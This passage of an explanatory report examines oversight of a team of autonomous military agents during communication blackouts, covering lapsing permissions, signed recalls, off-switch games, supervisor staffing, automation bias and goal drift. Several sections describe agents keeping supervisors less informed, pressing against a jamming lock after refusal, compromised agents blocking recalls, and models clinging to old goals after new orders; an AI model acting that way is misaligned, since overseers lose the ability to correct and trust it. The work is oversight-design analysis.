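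3. The team would then use that authority at a time when nobody can correct it.

The agents' permissions to steer clear of other vessels, warn ships, call for help and go home should never lapse, because losing them would make the team more dangerous.

American nuclear bomber crews followed a version of this rule during the Cold War. When launched on an alert, they flew to a set point and turned back unless they received an authenticated order to continue, so losing contact could not start a war.

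US policy on autonomous weapons also used to mention lost contact explicitly. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, required that if communications degraded or failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops that provision, so designers no longer have a clear instruction about lost contact. The practical change may be small, because under both versions a weapon that starts to choose its own targets when the link fails generally needs senior approval.

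Two other provisions of the 2023 text matter for the strait. Under the first, operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles need no senior review if they target only objects, not people. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the older version, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that it was written for weapons with people on site, who could shut down a faulty one by hand. A self-defence gun on one of the team's boats would probably not qualify for the exemption, because operators must be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, and nobody can do that during a silence of nearly 12 hours.

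The other provision exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would normally include jamming a radar. No senior official therefore has to review the rule for what the team may jam while it is out of contact, so the commander has to write that rule unprompted.

The text may become less strict still. In June 2026, a week after the president ordered an update, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision, including the risk that it could limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement over force.

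### The military objection

Many officers would object that this rule makes the team weakest when it is needed most. An opponent who learns that the team's permission to jam lapses after three days will jam the link for three days and act on the fourth.

Some weapons can already operate without a communications link. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US attack drone, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the connection. Russia's V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets without a link. A side that limits what its machines do without a link may lose to an opponent that uses weapons like these.

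There is also a reasonable argument for giving isolated subordinates more discretion. It makes sense for them to ask permission when that is easy, but when they can't, someone on the scene has to decide. Before Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson told his captains that if they could not see or understand his signals, they would not go far wrong by attacking an enemy ship.

This argument works well when contact fails by accident, but badly when the opponent can decide when contact fails. Nelson's order is also compatible with the rule, because his captains already had orders to fight. Losing sight of the signals meant they no longer had to wait for instructions, but it did not authorize them to attack a new enemy. The Switchblade likewise pursues a target that a person chose. The rule forbids only permissions that the team gains because contact has failed, so a commander who wants the team to keep strong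 permissions while isolated can grant them before launch and let them run until they expire.

British nuclear submarines are an exception, because silence does widen the captain's authority. Each submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding from several checks that an attack has destroyed the British state. But no attacker benefits from convincing a captain that it has destroyed Britain. In the strait, however, an opponent who wanted to look like the victim might benefit greatly from provoking the team into firing.

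The objection is still right that some attacks will succeed that a team with more freedom to act would have stopped. The Department of Defense itself does not define minimising failure as never engaging targets. Commanders can make such attacks less likely to succeed by adding relay aircraft or keeping a crewed ship a few hours away. Allowing the team to fire whenever the opponent jams its communications would also help, but it would be far too dangerous.

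### A permission that lapses after 72 hours

Time-limited authority is delegated authority that lapses unless a person renews it. It suits a jammed environment because it lapses without needing a message that an opponent could block. It also helps satisfy the 2023 directive, which Scharre reads as ruling out autonomous weapons with no limit on time and area.

Suppose the permission to jam radars lapses after 72 hours without contact, and supervisors renew it in every contact window that works. The 72 hours start when a working window closes. Windows close every 12 hours, so the permission lapses if the next six all fail.

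The chance that any particular six consecutive windows all fail is 1 in 64. Such a run could start at any of 37 points in the mission, but the risk of at least one is lower than the 58% you get by adding up their chances, because runs can overlap. A run of eight lost windows contains three runs of six, so the sum counts it three times, but the permission lapses only once.

The correct method counts only the first run. Let *q*(*n*) be the probability that the team has lost six windows in a row at some point in the first *n* windows. For the first such run to end at window *n*, the last six windows must all fail, the one before them must work, and no run of six may have occurred earlier. The first two conditions together have probability (1/2)⁷, or 1/128. This gives

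*q*(*n*) = *q*(*n* − 1) + (1 − *q*(*n* − 7)) / 128

starting from *q*(6) = 1/64, with *q* equal to zero for fewer than six windows. After 42 windows, *q* is 0.268, so the permission lapses at least once in about 27% of missions.

The same method works for other limits.

| Permission lapses after | Windows lost in a row | Chance of at least one lapse | Average time without the permission, out of 504 hours |
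|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 | Over 99.9% | 120 hours |
| 48 hours | 4 | 77% | 29 hours |
| 72 hours | 6 | 27% | 7 hours |
| 96 hours | 8 | 7% | 2 hours |
| 120 hours | 10 | 2% | Under 1 hour |

The average gap between working windows is 24 hours. A limit of that length would lapse in almost every mission, so planners have to base the limit on the longest plausible silence. But a longer limit also leaves more time for harm. A team that misses the news of a ceasefire may go on jamming for up to three days under a 72-hour limit, and for up to five under a 120-hour one.

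If windows fail only by chance, the team loses only about seven hours of authority on average under a 72-hour limit. But an opponent who knows the timetable can block six windows with two hours of jamming, spread over three days. The commander should therefore assume that the opponent can take away the team's permission to jam, and should not approve a mission that makes sense only with that permission.

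Several details decide whether the limit works.

- The clock should run from the time when the officer signed the renewal. If it restarted whenever an agent received one, old renewals passing around the team could keep the permission alive indefinitely.
- Each agent needs its own clock, because an opponent may be able to fake the time signal from satellites.
- A renewal should be a person's decision. If software renews the permission whenever the radios connect, the limit shows only that the radios work.

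People can also let a timer run out by mistake. NASA's Voyager 2 probe switches to its backup receiver if it receives no command for about a week, in case the main one has broken. In April 1978, controllers neglected to send anything for that long, and the probe switched. The backup was faulty, and the main receiver failed for good soon after the probe switched back to it. Supervisors of the strait mission should be able to see how much time each permission has left.

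### Recall orders

A lapsed permission narrows what the team does but doesn't bring it home. Supervisors need a recall order for that, and if the order gets through, it can work much faster than a timer.

The agents must be able to tell a real recall from a forged one, usually by checking a digital signature. Headquarters signs the order with a secret key, and each agent carries a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. An opponent who captures a boat therefore can't use its key to forge an order. The order should also name the mission and carry a number or date. Otherwise, an opponent could record a genuine recall from an exercise and send it again.

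Any check that blocks forged orders can also block genuine ones. If a recall needs two officers' signatures and one officer is asleep, the team carries on. But if anyone with a radio can recall the team, the opponent will quickly do so. Since a false recall ends a mission and a missed one may lead to deaths, recalls should be easier to issue than permissions. Any one of several named people should be able to sign a recall, while only the named officer can approve lethal force.

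Recalls and renewals should also use different keys, so that someone who stole the recall key could send the team home but not give it new authority.

Agents can act on unsigned requests to stop if the effect is small and local. If a coastguard station reports on an open channel that a ferry has lost its radar guidance, the nearest aircraft could stop jamming that one radar and report the call. An opponent can fake such a call, but it would end the jamming of only one radar.

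The first agent to receive a recall order has to pass it on. DARPA assumes for DICE that agents do not communicate with everyone, so the order may need several steps to reach all of a team of that kind. If every agent that had the order passed it to one new agent an hour, all 40 would have it in six hours. Supervisors wait 18 hours on average for a window in which they can send the order, so a typical recall would take about a day even if the team had not split. A compromised agent can't forge the order but can refuse to pass it on, so each agent should send it to several neighbours.

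Some groups may never receive the recall. Supervisors should count every agent that has not acknowledged the order as still active, and warn ships in the area. For groups that miss the order, the time limits take the place of a recall. If the last renewal was 50 hours ago, supervisors know that the permission to jam ends within 22 hours, whether or not anyone can reach the team. Agents that receive the order should deliver it to nearby groups before leaving, if they have enough fuel.

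### Why an agent might wait for an answer

The stops and limits described so far rely on locks outside the agent. Another approach is to build an agent whose objective gives it a reason to wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a rational machine has a reason to let a person switch it off.

In the off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to decide. The robot has the same goal as the human but doesn't know how good the action would be for the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this value as a random draw from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result.

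Suppose an agent in the strait is deciding whether to jam a radar. It estimates a 70% chance that the radar is guiding an attack, which would make jamming worth +10, and a 30% chance that it is guiding a ferry, which would make jamming worth −20.

- Jamming at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Asking an officer who always decides correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the officer blocks the harmful cases.

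The agent gains 6 by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write this gain as Δ. If *U* is the value of the action, and the human allows it only when it does good, then

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }

The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit from the good cases and the expected harm from the bad ones, here the smaller of 7 and 6. It can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks both cases are possible. An agent that shares the officer's aims then has no reason to disable its off switch.

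The result depends on how unsure the agent is and how often the officer is right. If the officer is right with probability *r*, asking is worth 7*r* − 6(1 − *r*), which beats acting at once when *r* is above 54%. If the agent is 95% sure that the radar is guiding an attack, acting at once is worth 8.5, and asking is better only if the officer is right more than 90% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake, but reach the similar conclusion that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one isn't much use.

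The game also assumes that the officer answers immediately and that asking loses nothing. Suppose the chance to jam will last only until the next communication window, which works half the time, and that the agent leaves the radar alone if no answer comes. For the agent that is 70% sure, asking a perfect officer is now worth 3.5, which is still better than acting. For the agent that is 95% sure, asking is worth 4.75 and acting is worth 8.5. The more confident an agent is, the more a slow link weakens its reason to wait, even if the agent is wrong.

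### When the agent knows more than the officer

In the original game, the human has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side know something that the other doesn't. In one example, an assistant has code that would delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

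| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best by allowing the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and waits only when it has new-system code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Both do better when the assistant acts without asking in one case, even though the human is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

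In some simpler cases, one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, so it can make the decision alone. If the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human without loss.

In the strait, the agent has live sensor data, while the officer knows about the ceasefire talks and the wider war. A 20-minute window is too short for the agent to send everything it has seen, and by the time an answer arrives, the ferry may have left or another may have come. When the officer's answer is based on a late, incomplete report, it is a weaker guide to whether jamming would do good. In the extreme case, it is no better than a coin toss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent never does better by letting a random switch decide than by choosing the better of acting and switching off.

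Better reports can help, but they don't always make the agent more willing to wait. In Garber and colleagues' model, more communication never lowers the payoff when both sides play as well as possible. But the researchers also construct games in which adding one possible message turns an agent that always waits into one that almost never does, because the message makes possible a better joint plan that involves less waiting. If the human ignores what the agent's request itself reveals, better information for the human can even lower the payoff. An agent might then do better by keeping the human less informed, which is a good reason not to let agents alone choose what supervisors see.

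These models assume that the agent has exactly the same aims as the human and that the game lasts for a single decision, so they don't justify letting isolated agents decide for themselves. Nobody can verify that the agents in the strait share the officer's aims, and a compromised agent doesn't. The lock on the jammer should therefore hold even when an agent calculates that waiting is wasteful.

The models are still useful because they predict that a confident agent will challenge that lock when a poorly informed officer is slow to answer. Repeated requests to use the jammer after a refusal may be a sign of this, so the checking program should log refused requests and send the log in the next working communication window.

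## Staffing the supervision

The agents save their questions while they are out of contact, so their supervisors receive them all in the same 20 minutes. To answer all 40 agents in the strait within one contact window, the mission needs about seven people, plus the officer named for lethal force. A standard formula gives an estimate of only four, but it is meant for robots that are always within reach. Even with enough supervisors, their approval means little unless the team's reports include information that could justify a refusal.

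### How many agents one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long a person needs to bring the robot back to that standard.

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

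Suppose an agent in the strait can go 30 minutes without attention and then needs 3 minutes of it. During those 30 minutes, its supervisor has time for ten others. The fan-out, or number of agents one person can supervise, is 30/3 + 1 = 11, so 40 agents need four supervisors.

Eleven agents per supervisor is an upper limit, because it keeps the supervisor busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, each supervisor can take seven agents, so the mission needs six people.

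Agents may also have to wait because the supervisor is helping another agent or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this wait to the interaction time. If agents wait 3 minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 11 to 30/(3 + 3) + 1 = 6. In their simulation, in which people supervised four drones on a mission against air defences, counting the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from problems that operators had not noticed. Capacity still fell by 36% when automation left operators with only exceptions to handle.

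Neglect time is also hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first timed how long simulated robots could run before they finished or got stuck. These times were too high because users stepped in earlier when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to cope. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, argues that older models are too optimistic because they do not separate what a robot can do from how its user behaves.

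Interaction time grows with the size of the team. Before helping a robot, a supervisor has to work out which one needs help and remember what it was doing. In the strait, that means catching up on at least half a day of activity, so the estimate of 3 minutes is probably too low.

### When every agent calls at once

Fan-out works when robots need help at different times, but in a contact window their requests all arrive at once. In 20 minutes, one person can complete six 3-minute interactions, so if all 40 agents are waiting, answering them takes seven people. Four people can complete only 24 interactions, which leaves 16 agents without an answer, and the next working window is on average a day away.

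The formula gives an even stranger result for agents that can manage alone between windows. With a neglect time of 11 hours and 40 minutes, the fan-out is 234, so by this measure one person could supervise nearly six teams of this size. The average workload is tiny, but all of it arrives within 20 minutes. To set staffing levels, planners should therefore divide the number of questions they expect in a window by the number one person can answer in that time.

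The mission needs two crews for its 40 agents because contact windows come every 12 hours for three weeks. The crews are in contact with the agents for at most 40 minutes a day, and can spend much of the remaining time studying the latest reports and agreeing on answers to likely questions. Fan-out doesn't count this preparation.

The sudden return of contact may cause mistakes. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Small changes in the number of drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but after a jump of eight or more, people did worse than when the number had stayed the same. After small decreases, they tended to report a higher workload than the new number alone would explain.

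This was a small online study of a very simple task. Still, supervisors in the strait go from no agents to as many as 40 in a moment, so it seems sensible to bring the agents onto their screens one group at a time.

### Which questions come first

Supervisors should send their own messages before answering questions, because the link may fail before the 20 minutes are over. A recall order, news of a ceasefire or a renewed permission concerns the whole team and takes little time to send.

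After that, the best measure of priority is how much an answer would improve on what the team will do by default before the next working window.

- A question about a suspected minelayer in the shipping lane comes near the top, because the default is to do nothing and a ship may hit a mine.
- A question about whether a distant vessel is a trawler can wait, because the team will keep watching it anyway.
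- A request to jam a radar that has since shut down needs no answer at all.

Supervisors can also save time by grouping questions. The agents share three models, so a dozen of them may send questions about the same fishing lamps, which a supervisor can resolve with one answer.

The officer assigned to decide on the use of lethal force should handle no other requests. Deciding on a request to attack may take all the time available, and an officer with five other agents waiting has a reason to hurry. The second crew needs a named backup with the same training as this officer.

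Agents should not rank their own requests, because a compromised agent could mark them all as urgent. Ten false emergencies would use up ten of the 24 answers that four people can give. Software at headquarters can instead rank requests by recorded facts, such as the type of action and the time left, and limit how many urgent requests each agent may send.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence on supervising a large mixed team comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on robot swarms in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines one of its teams at the final exercise, held at a US Army training site in November 2021. Two commanders, usually taking turns, wore a virtual reality headset and sent small drones and ground robots through a mock town. On the main days they had 81 to 93 real vehicles and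 at least 30 simulated ones. They mostly launched prepared plans or gave orders such as "search this building", and software could choose the vehicles.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Software used these readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds, and the researchers counted a score of 60 or more as overload. About 3% of the usable estimates from 12 shifts (377 of 12,181) reached that threshold. Adams and colleagues therefore answer yes to the question in their title.

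The average doesn't show when the overload occurred. The share rose to 16% during one shift while official visitors watched. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted just over four minutes, when the data network kept failing and the team had launched hardly any vehicles. One commander recalled giving orders when position data was at least half a minute late: "We were flying blind." In the strait, the supervisors' last picture is more than 11 hours old when a window opens. Poor communication may burden them more than the number of agents does.

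The study has several limits as evidence for a mission like the one in the strait.

- Both commanders had helped to develop the system, so they knew it far better than most officers would.
- The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers had to take visual workload from a model, although the job depended heavily on vision.
- Other people swapped batteries, watched for accidents and often told the commander what to do next.
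- Printed tags marked the people and objects in the town, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a fishing boat.
- Shifts lasted at most three and a half hours.

The most important limit is that the researchers measured how hard the commanders worked, not whether their decisions were right. A supervisor who approved every request without reading it would have a very low workload. Adams said in the Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

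A team in DARPA's underground robot contest had planned for very little human involvement, according to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021). In its first contest run, the one human supervisor it was permitted noticed that robots sometimes reported objects in the wrong place or as the wrong type. The team then gave the supervisor more ways to step in.

### Why people agree with the machine

Supervisors catch such errors only if they look for them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence against it, or to miss problems that the machine hasn't flagged. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Students with an automated aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without one responded correctly to 97% of the same events.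 When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their gauges were correct.

If the team in the strait asked to attack at each of its ten or so expected false alarms, and the officer wrongly agreed at a similar rate of 65%, the team would attack six or seven harmless boats. A trained officer should do better than students in a laboratory, but the students could check reliable gauges, while the officer has only what the team sends.

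Good performance can make this worse. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught only about a third of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. Supervisors may therefore be less prepared for an error in the third week in the strait if the first two were quiet.

Supervisors also need situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding its significance and anticipating what comes next. Operators can lose it through overload or boredom even with a perfect link. In the strait, they lose it at the end of every window and have to rebuild it at the start of the next.

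### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US crews of the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a missile diving towards it. The aircraft did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board.

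British investigators found that the crew lacked a direct link to their battalion headquarters, which could have given them a wider picture. Their training had also focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. On 2 April, Patriots in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

The Patriot crew in Kuwait were formally in charge and could have held their fire. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, lists five conditions for meaningful control that a NATO working group drew up. People need a free choice, a way to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The crew had the first two, but they had very little time, a poor picture of the airspace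 and no good way to tell when the system was wrong.

It would be unfair to blame the Patriot crew for trusting the system. If the track had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. The people who sent them out with so little information had far more time to think. A Pentagon advisory panel pointed out in 2005 that Patriots had observed friendly aircraft so often, perhaps millions of times, that even very rare errors could cause deaths.

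An officer in the strait has more than a minute, but is in a similar position. The officer must decide before the window closes, and nearly everything they know comes from the system requesting approval.

### What a report must contain

A report sent after a long silence should make it as easy for the supervisor to refuse a request as to approve it, such as an aircraft's request to jam a radar that isn't on the approved list.

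| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | A new radar on the north headland, first detected five hours ago and last detected 40 minutes ago. A ferry now passes it twice a day. |
| What the team is unsure of | Two models classify it as military and one as a harbour radar. No agent has a clear picture of the antenna. |
| What the team proposes | Jam it once, for ten minutes from 21:00, while two merchant ships pass. This would leave four of the eight permissions. |
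| What happens if no one answers | The team leaves the radar alone and keeps watching. The radar may track both ships. |

Each change needs a time, because the officer has to judge whether the facts will still hold when the team acts. The officer can investigate the team's doubts, such as whether the ferry runs at 21:00. The proposal has to be narrow, so that approval covers ten minutes of jamming and nothing else. The last part describes what would be lost if the officer refused, which here is fairly little.

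The evidence should come before the proposal, so that the officer can form a view before seeing the team's. The report also has to show which areas the team wasn't watching, because an empty patch on the map may mean that there were no ships there or that the aircraft assigned to it was refuelling.

All of this must fit in the time available. If an officer spends one of the three minutes reading, the report can be about 200 words long. Requests to use force deserve more time, and the officer should refuse any request they can't judge before the deadline.

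Planners can test whether officers are judging requests before approving them by including some that should be refused in rehearsals. An officer who approves all of the bad requests needs better reports, better training or both. Without such a test, a record of quick approvals is little evidence of judgement. Longo warns that operators can remain formally responsible while losing the practical means to object, as oversight becomes a series of prompts to confirm.

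### Summaries written by AI

Forty agents produce far more output in half a day than anyone can read in 20 minutes. An AI model can summarise that output in seconds and translate the reports of three models into common terms. But if one of the team's own models writes the summary, the system under supervision controls what its supervisors see.

A summary can mislead supervisors without any intent to deceive. Suppose the team mistakes trawlers for attack boats three times in one night and corrects itself each time. A summary of threats would leave out all three mistakes, which an officer needs to know about before approving an attack. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that fluent text can hide weak evidence, and that people may share a picture of events with an AI system while losing real oversight of it. Their paper is conceptual and reports no measurements,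 but the risk is plausible, especially since an agent may sometimes do better by keeping its supervisor less informed.

The safest arrangement is to have ordinary software fill in the most important facts directly from the logs. These include permissions used, requests refused, identifications corrected and agents missing. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) describes a company's engineering and operations system that follows this principle. Its reviewers audit structured records and the decisions of a rule-checking program rather than a language model's account of itself. An AI summary can still provide context if each statement links to the records behind it.

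A different model at headquarters could write the summary. It would be less likely to share the team's blind spots, but it could work only with the data that got through.

Supervisors can also check original records at random. If they check one in ten, they have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of ten omissions, but if there is only one omission, the chance is 10%. Random checks can therefore reveal that summaries regularly leave things out, but they will probably miss a single omission that leads an officer to approve an attack on a fishing boat. For requests to use force, the officer should see the original images and sensor readings.

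## Keeping each agent to its task over thousands of steps

Between contact windows, the agents in the strait have to keep to their tasks without reminders. Even a tiny chance of drifting at each step adds up over 10,000 steps, which is about one step every three minutes for 21 days. There appears to be no published test in which an agent kept to its role for that long against an opponent. Planners should therefore expect some agents to drift, and focus on noticing it early and limiting the harm.

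### How an agent drifts

Role drift is when an agent starts doing something other than its assigned task, which is different from doing that task badly. Suppose an aircraft's task is to watch fishing boats and report on them. Mistaking a trawler for a patrol boat would be an ordinary error. But if by the second week the aircraft is flying low over trawlers to drive them out of the shipping lane, it has drifted, even if it identifies every boat correctly. Scoring the aircraft on results can miss this, because the lane may be clearer than before.

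One common cause of drift is crowded context. At each step, the model reads its orders and a record of what has happened since. After thousands of steps, the orders are a few lines in a very long text, and the software may have shortened them to make room. DARPA partly blames attention, the mechanism by which most current models weigh the parts of their input, because it works poorly on long inputs. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and found evidence that agents increasingly copy patterns in the record as it grows. For example, an aircraft that has circled fifty trawlers may circle the next one simply because its record shows it circling the others.

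An agent can also save a guess to memory and later treat it as fact. DARPA notes that models often invent missing information instead of waiting for it. An agent might guess that a silent boat is hostile and save the note "hostile boat, north channel". A day later, it reads the note as an observation and plans around it. Misleading messages from an opponent or a mistaken peer do similar damage.

An agent may also form a new goal while pursuing the one its commander gave it. For example, an aircraft assigned to report on ships needs a clear view of them. If getting a clear view gradually becomes its goal, it may start asking the team's boats to herd ships into the open, which can look like diligence at first.

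### Inherited drift

Newer models resist goal drift much better than older ones, but they can inherit it from another agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had models manage an investment fund with orders to maximise profit, while messages urged them to cut emissions instead. The oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted, but the newer ones all held to their orders for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

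Each newer model then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and several continued in the wrong direction. In a harder version, the orders called for a change of goal partway through. Most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell holdings that no longer fitted it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests. Most models recovered far better in a second simulation, about ranking patients in an emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the task. The experiments were small, with five or ten runs each and a few dozen steps per run.

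An agent in the strait that takes over a task should therefore receive the original orders and the checked observations, but not its predecessor's whole record.

An agent that never drifts from its task can also fail to change course when its orders change. When Menon and colleagues replaced the original instruction with the opposite one partway through a run, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. An agent like that might go on jamming radars after the commander has sent news of a ceasefire. Any test of whether agents keep to their role should also check that they give it up when someone with the authority to change it tells them to.

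### Splitting error into bias and variance

To measure coherence, DICE's designers borrow an idea from statistics. If an agent faces the same situation many times, its average squared error splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the agent's average behaviour and the right behaviour. Variance is how widely its behaviour scatters around that average. DARPA proposes measuring incoherence as variance divided by total error. An agent's endurance is then the number of steps for which it stays within a limit set for the mission.

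Suppose three boats have orders to follow a suspicious vessel at a distance of 1,000 metres, and testers run the same situation many times.

| Boat | Distance it keeps | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 600 m | 160,000 | 0 | 160,000 | 0 |
| B | 800 m or 1,200 m, equally often | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1 |
| C | 600 m or 1,000 m, equally often | 40,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 0.5 |

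Boat A makes the largest error but gets a perfect score for coherence because it makes the same error every time, while Boat B makes the smallest error and gets the worst possible score.

This matters most under attack, because an opponent usually wants to push agents in a particular direction. If false messages cause boat B to move in to 600 metres every time, its error quadruples while its incoherence falls from 1 to 0. A successful attack would therefore count as an improvement on this measure. DICE is due to measure coherence against adversaries in its second and third phases, so a reviewer should also ask for the bias and the total error.

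The calculation also needs many runs of the same situation and a known right answer. A simulation can provide both, but the real mission happens only once, so supervisors can't compute the score for a boat at sea.

### Longer runs, less consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) focus on the same measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which DARPA's briefing on DICE cites. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers per question to separate consistent errors from scattered ones.

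In every setting, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than usual for that question. Errors were substantially less consistent in the longer group, although accuracy was about the same.

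Larger models were not reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters, consistency increased with model size on easy questions but tended to decrease on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

Averaging did reduce variance. The researchers drew 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and combined them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias did not change. By the same rule, averaging four independent choices by boat B would cut its error from 40,000 to 10,000, but boat A's would stay at 160,000. An agent can't repeat a whole voyage and average the results, but it can make one important decision several times before acting and leave the radar alone if its answers differ.

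Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is plausible for the tasks they studied, which had clear right answers and no opponent. They also warn that bias, or systematic error, could dominate where people have specified the goal badly, and orders for a three-week watch are much harder to specify well than an exam question.

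### How small risks add up

If an agent has the same chance *p* of drifting at each step, its chance of getting through *n* steps without drifting is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the agent has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without drifting. Raising that to 99% requires a *p* of about 1 in a million. Even then, if 40 such agents drift independently, the chance that none of them drifts is only 67%.

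| Chance of drift per step | One agent holds for 1,000 steps | One agent holds for 10,000 steps | All 40 agents hold for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 2% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99% | 67% |
| 1 in 40 million | Over 99.99% | 99.98% | 99% |

The agents in the strait aren't independent, because they share three models. In the extreme case, agents on the same model always drift together. If each model then has a 99% chance of staying on task, the chance that the whole team stays on task rises to 97%, but if one model drifts, about a third of the team drifts.

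*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of language-model agents in business use, found that the risk of failure at each step also rises as a run goes on. It recommends planning for less endurance than a constant risk would suggest. Failures also cluster on particular tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o, by now an old model, completed 61% of customer-service tasks on one attempt and 25% in all eight of eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, it would have completed only about 2% of tasks all eight times. Some tasks must have been reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. An agent in the strait may likewise do well for weeks and then fail repeatedly when an unfamiliar kind of ship appears.

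The table also doesn't account for agents recovering from drift. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, an agent drifts about once per mission. If software detects and corrects this within 50 steps, or two and a half hours, the agent is off task for about 0.5% of the mission. If correction has to wait for supervisors, who take 18 hours on average to reach the agent, the share rises to about 3.6%, which means one or two of the 40 agents are off task at any moment. Quick correction is a much more realistic aim than a drift rate of 1 in 40 million. But it isn't enough for actions that people can't undo, so the jammer and the weapons still need their locks.

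### DICE's targets and the present evidence

In DICE's first phase, agents must keep to their roles over multiple steps with no attack. The target is 1,000 steps under attack in the second phase and 10,000 in the third. The attacks may only manipulate the information an agent reads. DARPA will also accept an agent that detects a suspicious exchange and declines to take part, though it would prefer one that carries on in its role. If agents in the strait withdraw from every suspicious exchange, an opponent can keep them idle by sending a steady stream of suspicious messages.

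The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a US organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. At this pace it would pass 504 hours, the length of the watch, in early 2028, well before DICE is due to end.

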